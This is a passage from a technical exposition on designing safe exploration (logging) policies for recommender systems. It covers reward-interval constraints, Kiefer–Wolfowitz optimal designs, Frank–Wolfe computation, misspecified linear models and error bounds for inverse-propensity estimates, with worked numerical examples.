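An upper bound on the audiobook has no effect by itself, however low it is. If the podcast and the playlist might earn nothing, the audiobook could still be the baseline's only source of reward, and the constraint protects a fraction of that reward. Lower bounds are what create room to explore. When the audiobook is the only item below its floor and the others share a lower bound L, it can fall below the floor by

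s = (1 − α) L/(U − L).

This formula depends only on the ratio of L to U. Bounds of 0.02 and 0.035 would justify uniform logging just as well as 0.4 and 0.7, so the method can also work for platforms with low click rates.

The benefit also depends on how good the production policy is. Suppose the true streaming rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, π0 favours the best item, and the platform knows each rate to within 0.05. The best design then has g = 3.66, only a little better than water-filling. Knowing the rates exactly would only lower g to 3.43, because exploring does reduce reward here. With true rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and equally wide intervals, π0 neglects the best item, and uniform logging is safe.

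### Offsetting a loss in one context with a gain in another

Without side information, each context must be safe by itself. With it, Zhu and Kveton combine the contexts in one constraint and weight each by its share of visits, C(x):

Σx C(x) Σa [πe(a | x) − α π0(a | x)] r̄(x, a) ≥ 0 for every r̄ in the intervals.

Suppose half of all visits come in the morning and half in the evening, and π0 is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) in both. In the morning, the podcast and the playlist earn at least 0.4 and the audiobook at most 0.7. In the evening, the bounds are looser, at 0.2 and 0.9. If each context must be safe by itself, the evening probabilities can't exceed 0.289, so g is 3.47 overall.

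Now let the podcast and the playlist each have probability x in both contexts. When the audiobook is below its floor, the worst-case margin over the safety requirement is 0.236 − 0.6x in the morning and 0.404 − 1.4x in the evening. These add up to 0.64 − 2x, so x can rise to 0.32, which lowers g to 3.13.

Evening users may bear the loss. In their worst case, the logging policy earns 0.452 per visit, or 73% of the 0.62 the baseline would earn, while morning users are guaranteed 88%. If evening visits made up only a fifth of the total, uniform logging would be safe overall, but evening users could get as little as 70% of the baseline reward. The constraint does little to protect a small group because that group contributes little to the weighted sum. In this example, evening users are also the group whose preferences the platform knows least about.

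Whether this is acceptable depends on what the reward represents. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) instead requires expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every round, so that no user of a recommender system becomes severely dissatisfied and no patient in a trial gets a much worse therapy. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) describes the gap between the baseline's reward and the required level as an exploration budget for each stage, in contrast to rules that limit only the cumulative loss. The equivalent here is to give each context its own constraint.

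A platform could also combine the two approaches by requiring 80% overall and at least 75% in each context. The same linear program can include both requirements. In the example, x becomes 0.311 and g is 3.22, so the extra protection for evening users requires about 3% more visits than the design without it.

Offsetting also depends on the mix of contexts. At x = 0.32, the morning's guaranteed gain exactly covers the evening's possible loss, so the guarantee fails if more than half the visits come in the evening, even if every reward interval is correct. A separate constraint for each context doesn't depend on the mix.

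### Where the intervals come from

The most obvious source of reward ranges is the production log. If an item has n showings with rewards between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality its true rate is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of its logged average with probability at least 1 − δ. In 1,000 visits under π0, the three items get about 100, 300 and 600 showings. For all three intervals to be correct together with 95% probability, the platform can set δ = 0.05/3 for each item, which gives half-widths of 0.155, 0.089 and 0.063.

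Suppose the logged averages are 0.5 for the podcast, 0.2 for the playlist and 0.3 for the audiobook. The lower bounds are 0.345 for the podcast and 0.111 for the playlist, and the audiobook's upper bound is 0.363. Under uniform logging, the surplus is at least 0.098 and the shortfall is at most 0.053, so a thousand visits of ordinary production data would be enough to justify it.

In real catalogues, though, the items that most need exploration have been shown the least, so their intervals are the widest. For an item that π0 never shows, the lower bound stays at zero unless the platform has some other source of information.

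One such source is a model that predicts rewards from item and user features. Douglas and colleagues warn that using noisy predictions directly in the design inflates the variance of later estimates. They recommend shrinking each prediction towards the average across actions in the same context, by an amount that depends on how noisy the predictions are. Shrinkage improves a point estimate, but a safe design still needs an interval around it.

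Zhu and Kveton also allow intervals built from a prior, a probability distribution describing the platform's beliefs before it collects data. We can be 95% confident in a 95% interval from a prior only if the prior is right. In a chemotherapy example from *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026), some patients lack DPD, an enzyme that breaks down the drug 5-fluorouracil, so a dosing model that omits DPD status will be wrong for them. The paper derives the minimum loss from exploring enough to overcome a confidently wrong prior. A designer can calculate this minimum before treating anyone. If the prior puts 99% of its weight on a wrong dose and divides the rest equally among four others, the right dose starts with 1/396 of the wrong one's weight.

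### How interval errors affect the guarantee

Zhu and Kveton's basic design treats the intervals as certain. If they all hold with probability at least 1 − δ, then so does the safety guarantee. A platform with many actions has to set δ for the whole collection, because on average about 50 of 1,000 separate 95% intervals would miss the true value. With the same number of showings per item, this correction makes Hoeffding intervals for 1,000 items only about 1.5 times as wide as those for three.

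The platform builds its intervals once and keeps the logging policy fixed, so if a bound is wrong, expected reward may be below the safety level for the whole logging period. A 5% error probability therefore doesn't mean that the platform falls below that level on 5% of visits.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, which limits how often individual decisions turn out worse than the baseline by more than a set tolerance. The baseline's outcome is not observed when the system does something else, so the method uses past data to estimate an upper bound on it. It fits a predictor to part of the data, measures how far outcomes exceed the predictions on the rest, and adds a high quantile of these errors to each new prediction. If this bound fails with probability 0.01 and the total violation rate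 may be 0.05, the algorithm must target a violation rate of about 0.04. With four such bounds in the constraint, the target drops to about 0.01, which leaves little room to explore.

### When the intervals are wrong or out of date

Suppose the platform uses the design with bounds of 0.2 and 0.9, but the podcast and the playlist actually earn 0.1 each and the audiobook earns 0.9. The baseline would earn 0.58 and the logging policy would earn 0.438, which is 76% of the baseline's reward instead of the guaranteed 80%. The design with bounds of 0.4 and 0.7 falls further short when its bounds are wrong. If the podcast and the playlist earn 0.1 each and the audiobook earns 0.7, its uniform logging policy earns only 65% of the baseline's reward.

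The platform can limit the damage by adding a second set of floors that doesn't depend on the intervals. For example, requiring πe(a) ≥ 0.7 π0(a) for every action guarantees 70% of the baseline's reward whatever the rewards are. With bounds of 0.4 and 0.7, the design becomes (0.29, 0.29, 0.42), and g rises from 3.00 to 3.45. This loses much of the benefit of the side information, so it makes most sense for a platform that doubts its intervals.

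Safe Bayesian optimisation, which looks for good settings of a system while avoiding ones that might be unsafe, has the same problem. Many of its algorithms need an upper limit on how irregular the unknown reward function can be. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that an invalid limit easily leads to safety violations, while a very cautious one can leave the algorithm unable to classify any new settings as safe to try. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) adds that engineers can't currently derive a valid limit from the kind of knowledge they usually have.

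*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the limit from data and proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability. But the proof assumes that the true function's irregularity comes from the same distribution as the irregularity of randomly generated functions, which may be no easier to justify. Reward intervals are easier to interpret than these limits, and setting them too cautiously does less harm, because the platform can still use the water-filling design even if it widens every interval to [0, 1].

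Intervals can also become wrong over time. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that platforms often work with logs from a policy that ran weeks or months earlier, and that standard estimators assume nothing has changed since. Adding more old data narrows the intervals but does not correct the error this assumption causes.

When the mix of people changes, as when a trial moves to a hospital with older patients, Avery and colleagues give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. In their synthetic tests, violations stayed below the permitted rate when the weights were right. The guarantee failed when they ignored a sudden change, and an early change did the most harm. For gradual drift, they take the baseline action at every other step to keep their data fresh, which halves the traffic left for exploration. Reweighting can't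 help if the same kind of user starts to respond differently to the same item.

That sort of change can be hard to notice. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a retailer that sets its orders using a model fitted to old sales. If a store keeps placing the same order and selling out, the retailer can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. Similarly, a platform that never shows the podcast can't see that listeners have lost interest in it, so it will keep using an old lower bound to justify exploration that now loses too much reward.

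Parikh and colleagues also set a budget for exploration losses, but they calculate the losses using the fitted model, so the budget limits real losses only if the system hasn't changed. A design based on old intervals has the same limitation. In their vending machine simulation, collecting extra data was worth little when stocking mistakes were cheap. Strategies that experimented on a sample of machines did best in most scenarios where mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines.

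*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) describes safe optimisation under changing rewards as still under-explored. As a simple precaution, a logging policy can widen its reward intervals as they age. Suppose streaming rates can move by at most 0.02 a week and the initial bounds are 0.4 and 0.7. After w weeks, the bounds are 0.4 − 0.02w and 0.7 + 0.02w, and uniform logging remains safe for about three and a half weeks. The platform then has to shift probability back to the audiobook, and by week 20 the lower bound has reached zero and the design is water-filling again. The limit of 0.02 a week is an assumption, and production logs can test it only for items that π0 shows often enough.

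## Many actions described by features: the linear reward model

The designs so far treat items as unrelated, so g can't be lower than K, the number of items. A large catalogue therefore takes many visits to explore, even without a safety constraint. To get a standard error of at most 0.03 for every item's streaming rate, a platform needs about 278 visits per unit of g, which is about 28,000 visits for 100 items and 2.8 million for 10,000. If each action is a whole page layout, filling five ordered slots from just 20 items gives about 1.9 million actions.

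Zhu and Kveton deal with this by describing each action with d numbers, its features, and assuming that expected reward is linear in them:

r̄(a) = aᵀθ.

Here a is the item's feature vector, and θ is a vector of d unknown weights shared by all items. The product aᵀθ is the sum of each feature times its weight.

Suppose the two features are the proportions of speech and music in an item. A podcast is (1, 0), a playlist is (0, 1), and a music podcast that is half speech and half music is (½, ½). If the podcast has a streaming rate of 0.5 and the playlist 0.2, the model predicts a rate of 0.35 for the music podcast.

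### Learning about one item from another

The platform can estimate θ from the log by least squares. The precision of the estimate depends on the d × d matrix

G(π) = Σa π(a) a aᵀ,

which records how often the policy π shows each feature and in what combinations. If individual rewards have variance σ², the predicted reward of item a after n visits has a variance of about σ²/n times aᵀG(π)⁻¹a. The variance factor therefore becomes

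g(π) = maxa aᵀG(π)⁻¹a.

When every item has a feature of its own, G(π) is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities and aᵀG(π)⁻¹a equals 1/π(a), as before.

Now suppose the platform shows the podcast in half of all visits, the playlist in the other half, and never shows the music podcast. Under the linear model, aᵀG(π)⁻¹a is 2 for the podcast, 2 for the playlist and 1 for the music podcast, so g = 2. If the items were unrelated, g would be infinite. The prediction for the music podcast is the most precise, even though the platform never showed it, because it averages two independent estimates.

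### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, worked out how small g can get. If the feature vectors span d dimensions, their theorem makes three conditions on a policy π equivalent:

1. π maximises log det G(π), the logarithm of the determinant.
2. π minimises g(π).
3. g(π) = d.

Statisticians call a policy that meets the first condition D-optimal and one that meets the second G-optimal.

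The value of g can't be below d because the largest value of aᵀG(π)⁻¹a is at least its average over the items that π shows. That average is the trace of G(π)⁻¹G(π), which is the d × d identity matrix, so it equals d.

To see why some policy reaches d, start from the one that maximises log det G and move slightly towards another policy π′. The determinant's logarithm changes at the rate

Σa π′(a) aᵀG(π)⁻¹a − d,

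which can't be positive at a maximum. If π′ always shows a single item a, this means aᵀG(π)⁻¹a ≤ d. The same argument works for every item, so g is at most d.

With 100 items and four features, the smallest g is therefore 4 instead of 100. The design width falls from 10 to 2, and the platform needs about 1,100 visits instead of 28,000 for the same precision. Adding more items doesn't raise this minimum as long as four features still describe them.

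The theorem also makes a proposed design π easy to check. If aᵀG(π)⁻¹a is at most d for every item a, no policy does better. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that this makes it unnecessary to compare π with every other design.

There is a best design that shows at most d(d + 1)/2 different items, which is 10 when d = 4 and 5,050 when d = 100. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a design that uses only about 630 items for 100 features, although its g may be up to twice the minimum.

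Kiefer and Wolfowitz's designs are proportions, which a logging policy can use as the probabilities of drawing each item. Finding the best proportions is a convex problem, but assigning a whole number of visits to each item is harder. *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021) describes that version as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

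### An ellipsoid of possible weights

The linear model also changes what safety requires. A policy's value depends only on its average features, m(π) = Σa π(a) a, because V(π) = m(π)ᵀθ. Suppose π0 always shows the music podcast. A logging policy that instead splits visits evenly between the podcast and the playlist has the same average features, so under the model it earns the same reward whatever θ is. The platform therefore gets g = 2 without losing any reward. If it treated the items as unrelated, α = 0.9 would require it to show the music podcast in 90% of visits.

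Most exploration does change the average features, and then the platform needs some knowledge of θ. Zhu and Kveton express this as an ellipsoid, in place of separate intervals for each reward:

Θ = {θ : (θ − θ̄)ᵀS⁻¹(θ − θ̄) ≤ 1}.

The centre θ̄ is the best estimate of θ, and the matrix S determines how far θ may be from it in each direction. Least squares on a production log gives an ellipsoid of this form with S proportional to G(π0)⁻¹/n, so it is widest in the directions that the production policy explores least.

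Write b = m(πe) − α m(π0) for the logging policy's average features minus α times the baseline's. The policy is safe if bᵀθ ≥ 0 for every θ in Θ. Every such θ has the form θ̄ + S^½u, where u is a vector of length at most 1, so

bᵀθ = bᵀθ̄ + (S^½b)ᵀu.

The last term is smallest when u has length 1 and points directly away from S^½b, where it equals −√(bᵀSb). The infinitely many constraints therefore reduce to one:

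bᵀθ̄ ≥ √(bᵀSb).

The left side is the margin over the safety requirement at the best estimate of θ, and the right side is the most that uncertainty about θ could reduce that margin. Zhu and Kveton obtain the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Both g and the set of safe policies are convex, so any local minimum of the design problem is also a global minimum.

### Why a ball centred at zero leaves almost no freedom

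A platform that knows nothing about θ might try a ball around zero, and Zhu and Kveton first state the constraint for all θ of length at most 1. But if the centre is zero, the left-hand side of the formula is zero, so b must be zero too. The logging policy would have to satisfy

m(πe) = α m(π0).

This is because a ball centered at zero contains −θ whenever it contains θ, and if the policy has a positive margin at θ, it has a negative margin of the same size at −θ.

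Even the production policy fails this test when α is below 1, unless its average features are all zero. When every item has its own feature, no policy can pass, because its probabilities would have to sum to α instead of 1.

Weights that imply negative rewards cause the problem. Zhu and Kveton also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which excludes these weights. Once the platform excludes them, a policy is safe exactly when b is a sum of feature vectors with non-negative coefficients. In the example where π0 always shows the music podcast, a safe policy with α = 0.9 must then have average proportions of speech and music of at least 0.45 each, so the minimums apply to features instead of items.

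For a platform without an ellipsoid, Zhu and Kveton suggest using the methods for unrelated items. Water-filling is safe under the linear model too, but its floors can be stricter than necessary, and it doesn't minimise the linear version of g.

### A two-item example by hand

Zhu and Kveton illustrate the design with two items, each with its own feature. The production policy is (0.2, 0.8) and α = 0.9. The ellipsoid has centre (1, 2) and S = 0.1 I, where I is the identity matrix, so it is a circle of radius 0.316. These rewards exceed 1, but dividing them all by 3 would bring them into range without changing any of the designs.

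Let p be the first item's probability under the logging policy. The scaled baseline is (0.18, 0.72), so b = (p − 0.18, 0.28 − p). The margin at the centre is (p − 0.18) + 2(0.28 − p) = 0.38 − p, and the safety constraint is

0.38 − p ≥ √(0.1 [(p − 0.18)² + (p − 0.28)²]).

We want p as close to ½ as possible. Setting the two sides of the constraint equal and squaring gives 0.8p² − 0.668p + 0.13332 = 0, with solutions 0.33 and 0.505. We reject the second because it makes 0.38 − p negative, so the best safe design is (0.330, 0.670). At this design, both sides of the constraint equal 0.05 and the design width is 1.74.

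The worst weights for this design are (0.7, 2.1). With these weights, the production policy earns 1.82 per visit and the logging policy earns 1.638, exactly 90% as much.

| Design | Probability of item 1 | Design width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0.230 | 2.085 |
| Water-filling, no knowledge of rewards | 0.280 | 1.89 |
| Separate interval of ±0.316 for each reward | 0.322 | 1.76 |
| Circle of radius 0.316 | 0.330 | 1.74 |
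| Rewards known exactly | 0.380 | 1.62 |
| Uniform (unsafe) | 0.500 | 1.414 |

The circle allows slightly more exploration than the intervals because it excludes the corner where both rewards are as unfavourable as possible. The plain mixture's width is about 20% larger than the safe design's (Zhu and Kveton's text gives 15%), so it needs about 43% more visits for the same precision. Uniform logging is unsafe even if the estimate is exactly right, because it would earn 1.5 and the constraint requires 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62.

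In a second version, the centre is (2, 1), so the production policy mostly shows the worse item. Uniform logging then has a margin of 0.42 at the centre, and uncertainty can reduce it by only 0.12. The safe design is therefore (0.5, 0.5), with a width of √2, or 1.414. The paper misprints this as 1.141.

### Computing the design for a large catalogue

With many items, the platform has to search for the design numerically. An ordinary gradient method could step outside the set of safe policies, and projecting the result back onto that set takes a lot of computation. Zhu and Kveton avoid projections with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly minimises a linear approximation of the objective:

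1. Start from the production policy.
2. Find the item â with the least certain reward under the current policy. Raising the probability of an item a changes g at the rate −(âᵀG(π)⁻¹a)².
3. Treat these rates as constant, and find the safe policy that would reduce g most.
4. Move part of the way towards that policy, choosing the step length that makes the true g smallest. Then return to step 2.

Every policy on the line between two safe policies is also safe, so the result of step 4 needs no correction.

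Step 3 would be an ordinary linear program if the safety constraint weren't curved. Zhu and Kveton replace the curve with straight cuts, which they add only as needed. They first solve the program without the safety constraint, then calculate the weights in Θ that violate safety most for that solution:

θ = θ̄ − Sb/√(bᵀSb).

They add the linear constraint bᵀθ ≥ 0 for this particular θ, solve again, and repeat until no weights in Θ violate safety.

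In the first two-item example, item 1 is the less certain, so the solution without cuts always shows it. The most violated weights are (0.762, 2.209), and their cut limits the probability of showing item 1 to 0.3327. The next weights, (0.701, 2.103), lower the limit to 0.3300. Since g decreases throughout from p = 0.2 to p = 0.33, the algorithm takes a full step and reaches the solution.

A finite number of linear cuts generally leaves a small part of the unsafe region in place, so an implementation has to stop at some tolerance. It can then move the result slightly towards a policy well inside the safe set. The production policy may not be suitable for this, or even as a starting point, because it satisfies the constraint only if its expected reward is non-negative for every θ in Θ.

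### Where the algorithm can get stuck

Zhu and Kveton calculate the gradient from one item, the least certain. This can fail when several items tie for least certain, because g then has a kink, where it has no single gradient.

The three-item example with π0 = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) shows the problem. Suppose each item has its own feature, α = 0.8, and the platform knows that the streaming rates are very close to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Uniform logging is safe and has g = 3. The algorithm first moves towards showing only the podcast, and g falls until the podcast's probability equals the playlist's at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), where g = 4. From this point, a step towards either one takes probability from the other and raises g, so the best step length is zero and the algorithm stops short of the optimum.

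Ties like this are common near good designs. At an unconstrained optimum, every item the policy shows has aᵀG(π)⁻¹a = d, because the average of this value under the policy is d and no item exceeds it.

One remedy is to approximate aᵀG(π)⁻¹a separately for every item and have the linear program minimise the largest approximation. From (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), this leads directly to uniform logging. Another remedy is to maximise log det G, which has no kinks. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification in Structured Bandits* (2021) tried the Frank–Wolfe algorithm with both objectives and found similar performance, as one would expect from the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. But those experiments had no safety constraint.

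### Does the equivalence survive the safety constraint?

Kiefer and Wolfowitz's result does not generally hold under a safety constraint. Their proof compares the best policy with policies that always show a single item, and the constraint usually forbids some of these. The value g = d may then be unattainable. In the first two-item example, d is 2, but the best safe design has g = 3.03.

Maximising log det G can also give a different policy from minimising g. Suppose the three items have known streaming rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, with the same π0 and α = 0.8. The safe policy with the smallest g is (0.291, 0.291, 0.417), with g = 3.43. The safe policy with the largest determinant is (0.281, 0.305, 0.414), with g = 3.56. It shows the playlist more often than the podcast because showing the playlist lowers the reward less. A platform using it would need about 4% more visits to guarantee the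 same precision.

The two objectives agree when items are unrelated and the platform knows nothing about rewards. Then log det G is the sum of the log probabilities. A small increase in probability raises this sum most when it goes to the least likely item, so maximising the sum while keeping each probability at or above its floor gives the water-filling design.

The loss from using the determinant also has a limit. If π is the safe policy with the largest determinant, the rate of change towards any other safe policy π′ can't be positive, so

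Σa π′(a) aᵀG(π)⁻¹a ≤ d.

Let π′ be the safe policy with the smallest g. For every item a, the matrix g(π′)G(π′) − a aᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so aᵀG(π)⁻¹a is at most g(π′) times the sum above. Therefore g(π) is at most d times the best safe value. This guarantee is weak when d is large, although the actual loss in the example is only 4%.

The same inequality replaces the original theorem's simple check. *Approximate D-optimal Experimental Design with Simultaneous Size and Cost Constraints* (2014) proves its own equivalence theorem for designs with limits on size and cost. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that, in general, such theorems test whether moving towards any permitted design would improve the criterion. For a safe logging policy, the platform can run this test by solving one more linear program with cuts.

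If a platform's software handles only unconstrained designs, the platform can give safety a weight in the objective instead. *The Statistical Compass* describes a result by Cook and Wong for studies with two information goals. Under regularity conditions, optimising one goal while guaranteeing a minimum for the other gives the same designs as optimising a weighted combination of the two. Convexity justifies a similar approach here, in which the platform minimises g minus a multiple of the safety margin and increases the multiple until the policy is safe.

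### How a wrong linear model affects the data

Suppose the true expected reward of each item differs from the best linear prediction by at most ε. With unlimited data, least squares removes the noise but not this error. Lattimore and colleagues' analysis shows that the fitted model's prediction for any single item can still be wrong by up to

ε(1 + √g).

The factor √g arises because the fit adjusts θ to match errors on the logged items, which can have a larger effect on other items. With 100 items, four features and the best unconstrained design, g is 4, so the error can reach 3ε. If the safety constraint raises g to 16, the error can reach 5ε. Minimising g therefore limits the error from a wrong model as well as the error from noise.

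Whether to use the model depends on how much data the platform will have. With 100 items, uniform logging without a model gives a standard error of at most 5/√n after n visits. The four-feature model gives at most 1/√n, plus a possible error of 3ε that more data doesn't reduce. The model's worst-case error becomes larger than the worst-case error without a model after about 700 visits if ε = 0.05, and after about 18,000 if ε = 0.01.

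Sometimes the features barely help a learner find the best item. Lattimore and colleagues, building on work by Du and others, describe a catalogue in which one item earns 1, the rest earn nothing, and the feature vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Setting θ equal to the winning item's feature vector predicts every reward to within ε. This works whichever item is the winner, so knowing that a linear model fits well doesn't help the learner find it. If ε is 0.5, 443 features are enough for such a catalogue of a million items. In the worst case, a learner has to try about half a million of them on average before finding the winner, even if the rewards contain no noise.

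A similar penalty affects algorithms that adapt as they learn. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reviews several whose guarantees allow a loss of about ε√d per decision, no matter how long they run.

Lattimore and colleagues note that the average squared error on items drawn the same way as the training data has no extra factor of d. A model can therefore do well in validation on held-out production visits and still be badly wrong about items that π0 rarely shows.

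The best design for a linear model may make the model's errors harder to detect. In the music podcast example, the design with g = 2 shows only the podcast and the playlist. Two weights can fit two average rewards perfectly, so the log can't be used to check the model's prediction for the music podcast. The IPS estimator can't evaluate policies that show the music podcast, so analysts would have to rely on the linear model for that too.

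Keeping some uniform exploration solves both problems and increases g only modestly. If 10% of visits show an item chosen uniformly at random and the rest follow the original design, g rises by at most 11%. The platform has to include those random visits when it checks safety.

Streaming rates can't be exactly linear over a wide range because they must stay between 0 and 1. A logistic model respects these limits by making the log-odds of streaming linear in the features. But the amount of information from a visit then depends on θ, since visits to an item that almost nobody streams provide little information about its log-odds. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) explains that the smallest worst-case uncertainty about the log-odds may be large, whereas g = d is always attainable for a linear model. The uncertainty about the streaming rates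 themselves still has a bound proportional to d, but the platform needs a preliminary estimate of θ to compute the design.

### How a wrong linear model affects safety

A wrong model can also make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose π0 always shows the music podcast, which has a streaming rate of 0.5, while the podcast and the playlist each have a rate of 0.3. A linear model with weights of 0.4 for speech and 0.4 for music predicts every rate to within 0.1. Any linear model predicts that splitting visits equally between the podcast and the playlist will earn as much reward as π0, but this policy actually earns only 60% as much.

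The constraint can allow for such errors. With α = 0.9, the platform needs a margin large enough to cover the worst combination of model errors:

bᵀθ̄ − √(bᵀSb) ≥ ε Σa |πe(a) − α π0(a)|.

The right-hand side includes a penalty for every change in an item's probability, even if the changes cancel out in the average features. Suppose the platform knows that both weights are 0.4 and that ε = 0.1. It can then assign 25% of visits to the podcast and the playlist, which gives g = 5. At the true rates, this policy earns 0.45, exactly 90% of the baseline.

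| Visits that still show the music podcast | g under the linear model | Reward at the true rates | Guaranteed share of baseline without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 0.48 | 90% |
| 75% | 5 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 70% | 4.33 | 0.44 | 70% |
| 0% | 2 | 0.30 | 0% |

A platform that can't quantify ε can add floors that don't depend on the model, just as it can when it doubts its reward intervals. The third row shows the result with floors of 70% of the production probabilities. These floors lose some precision compared with trusting the model completely, but g is still well below the 11 that the full floors allow.

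The ellipsoid needs the same caution if it comes from a linear fit to old data. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the log grows, while the error from a wrong model stays the same. If an earlier logging policy had g = 11, the fitted predictions could be off by as much as 4.3ε however many visits were logged. A very long log can therefore produce a small ellipsoid around the wrong weights, and the design would treat them as nearly certain.

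## What the logged data are worth for learning a new policy

All of these designs minimise g, the worst-case uncertainty over actions. But a platform collects the log to find a better policy, so the reward it loses by choosing a policy using the log rather than the true rates matters more. Zhu and Kveton prove that this loss is at most a multiple of g and shrinks as the log grows. Their bound is far too loose to decide how many visits to log, and it overstates the benefit of reducing g.

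### The error of a single estimate

Each of the n terms in an IPS estimate is a reward of at most 1 times a weight of at most g, so it lies between 0 and g. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of the terms, then gives

|V̂(π1) − V(π1)| ≤ g √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, for any one policy π1 that the analyst chose before seeing the log.

In the three-item example, a log of 1,000 visits under the production policy has g = 10, so the bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.43. On the same log, the estimate for the target policy that reverses the production probabilities has a standard error of 0.041, or an error of about 0.08 at 95% confidence. The bound is about five times this error because it allows for a term of 10 on every visit, when only a tenth of visits can produce one.

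The variance takes this into account. For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of one term is at most

Σa π1(a)² r̄(a)/πe(a) ≤ g Σa π1(a) r̄(a) = g V(π1) ≤ g.

The standard error therefore grows with √g instead of g. Bernstein's inequality turns this into a guarantee by using the variance as well as the range. Its error bound is

√(2g log(2/δ)/n) + g log(2/δ)/(3n),

where the first part is usually much the larger. The table compares the two bounds for 10,000 visits and δ = 0.05.

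| g | Hoeffding bound | Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 27 | 1.46 |

At g = 100, the Hoeffding bound gives a margin of 1.36, which is useless for a rate between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing an error of 0.05 would require 7.4 million visits with the Hoeffding bound and about 300,000 with the Bernstein bound. The last two rows match water-filling and the plain mixture in the earlier catalogue with one new item. Switching from the plain mixture to water-filling there makes the Bernstein bound about five times smaller, compared with twenty times for the Hoeffding bound.

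The difference also matters when a platform compares two similar designs. In the three-item example at α = 0.8, the tuned mixture has g = 4.88 and water-filling has g = 3.85. The Hoeffding bound grows in proportion to g, so it implies that the tuned mixture needs 61% more data for the same precision. If the variance is proportional to g, the tuned mixture needs 27% more. The exact worst-case variance, (g − 1)/n, gives 36%, but it occurs only if there is an item that users always stream.

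### Choosing the best of all policies

A guarantee for one policy isn't enough for choosing among many, because the policy with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose estimate is too high. Analysts can allow for this by requiring the guarantee to hold for all N candidates at once, which changes log(2/δ) in the Hoeffding bound to log(2N/δ). At δ = 0.05, choosing among 1,000 candidates makes the bound only 1.7 times wider.

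The set of all policies is infinite, so Zhu and Kveton can't count candidates in this way. They start from the policies that always show a single item:

1. In a context x with nx logged visits, they bound the error of the estimate for always showing item k. There are K items, |X| contexts and at most n possible values of nx. Making all these bounds hold together gives an error of at most g √(log(2K|X|n/δ)/(2nx)).
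2. Within a context, any policy is a weighted average of single-item policies. Both its true value and its IPS estimate are the same weighted average of theirs, so its error can't exceed the largest single-item error.
3. Adding up the contexts, each weighted by its share of the log, gives at most g √(|X| log(2K|X|n/δ)/(2n)).
4. The log may contain too many visits from some contexts and too few from others. This adds an error that doesn't depend on g.

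The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's error is at most

7g √(|X| log(4K|X|n/δ)/(2n)).

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate and π* the policy with the highest true value. In the worst case, the estimate for π* is too low by the full bound and the estimate for π̂ is too high by the same amount. The loss V(π*) − V(π̂) is therefore at most twice the bound, so the 7 becomes 14.

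The bound in the earlier conference version had an extra factor of √K, which makes it ten times larger for 100 items. Zhu and Kveton note that the new bound matches the standard bound for a finite set of policies, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing one of K items in each of |X| contexts gives K^|X| deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is |X| log K.

This agreement shows that extending the argument from one policy to all of them adds little unnecessary slack, but the bound can still be loose for a real log. In the three-item example with a single context and water-filling at α = 0.8, Zhu and Kveton's bound requires about 3 million visits for the platform to be 95% sure of losing at most 0.1 per visit. Applying Bernstein's inequality to the three single-item estimates requires about 15,000. If the analyst instead compares the items' average logged rewards, Hoeffding's inequality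 requires about 960 showings of each item, or roughly 3,700 visits in total.

The bound also weakens as the number of contexts grows. A platform that divides its users into 1,000 contexts needs about 1,000 times as many visits for the same guarantee as a platform with one context, because the bound allows for a separate choice in every context. Platforms that describe users in detail may never see the same context twice. They have to choose from a restricted class of policies, such as those that score items with one shared model, and this bound is no tighter for a restricted class.

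### Data on the best actions

Even with its dependence corrected to √g, a bound based on the least likely action can overstate how hard it is to learn a good policy. To find the best policy, a learner mainly needs data on the actions that policy would choose. It doesn't need precise estimates of bad actions, as long as it doesn't mistake them for good ones.

Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, use a method that guards against such mistakes by shrinking the largest weights. Translated from costs into rewards, a logged visit contributes

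(π(a)/λ) log(1 + λr/πe(a))

to the estimate for policy π, where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. Suppose λ = 0.01, the reward is 1 and π always picks the logged item. An item with logging probability 0.5 contributes 1.98, almost the same as its IPS weight of 2. At a logging probability of 0.01, the contribution is 69 instead of 100, and at 0.001 it is 240 instead of 1,000. A rarely shown item therefore can't win on the strength of one lucky visit as easily as it can under IPS.

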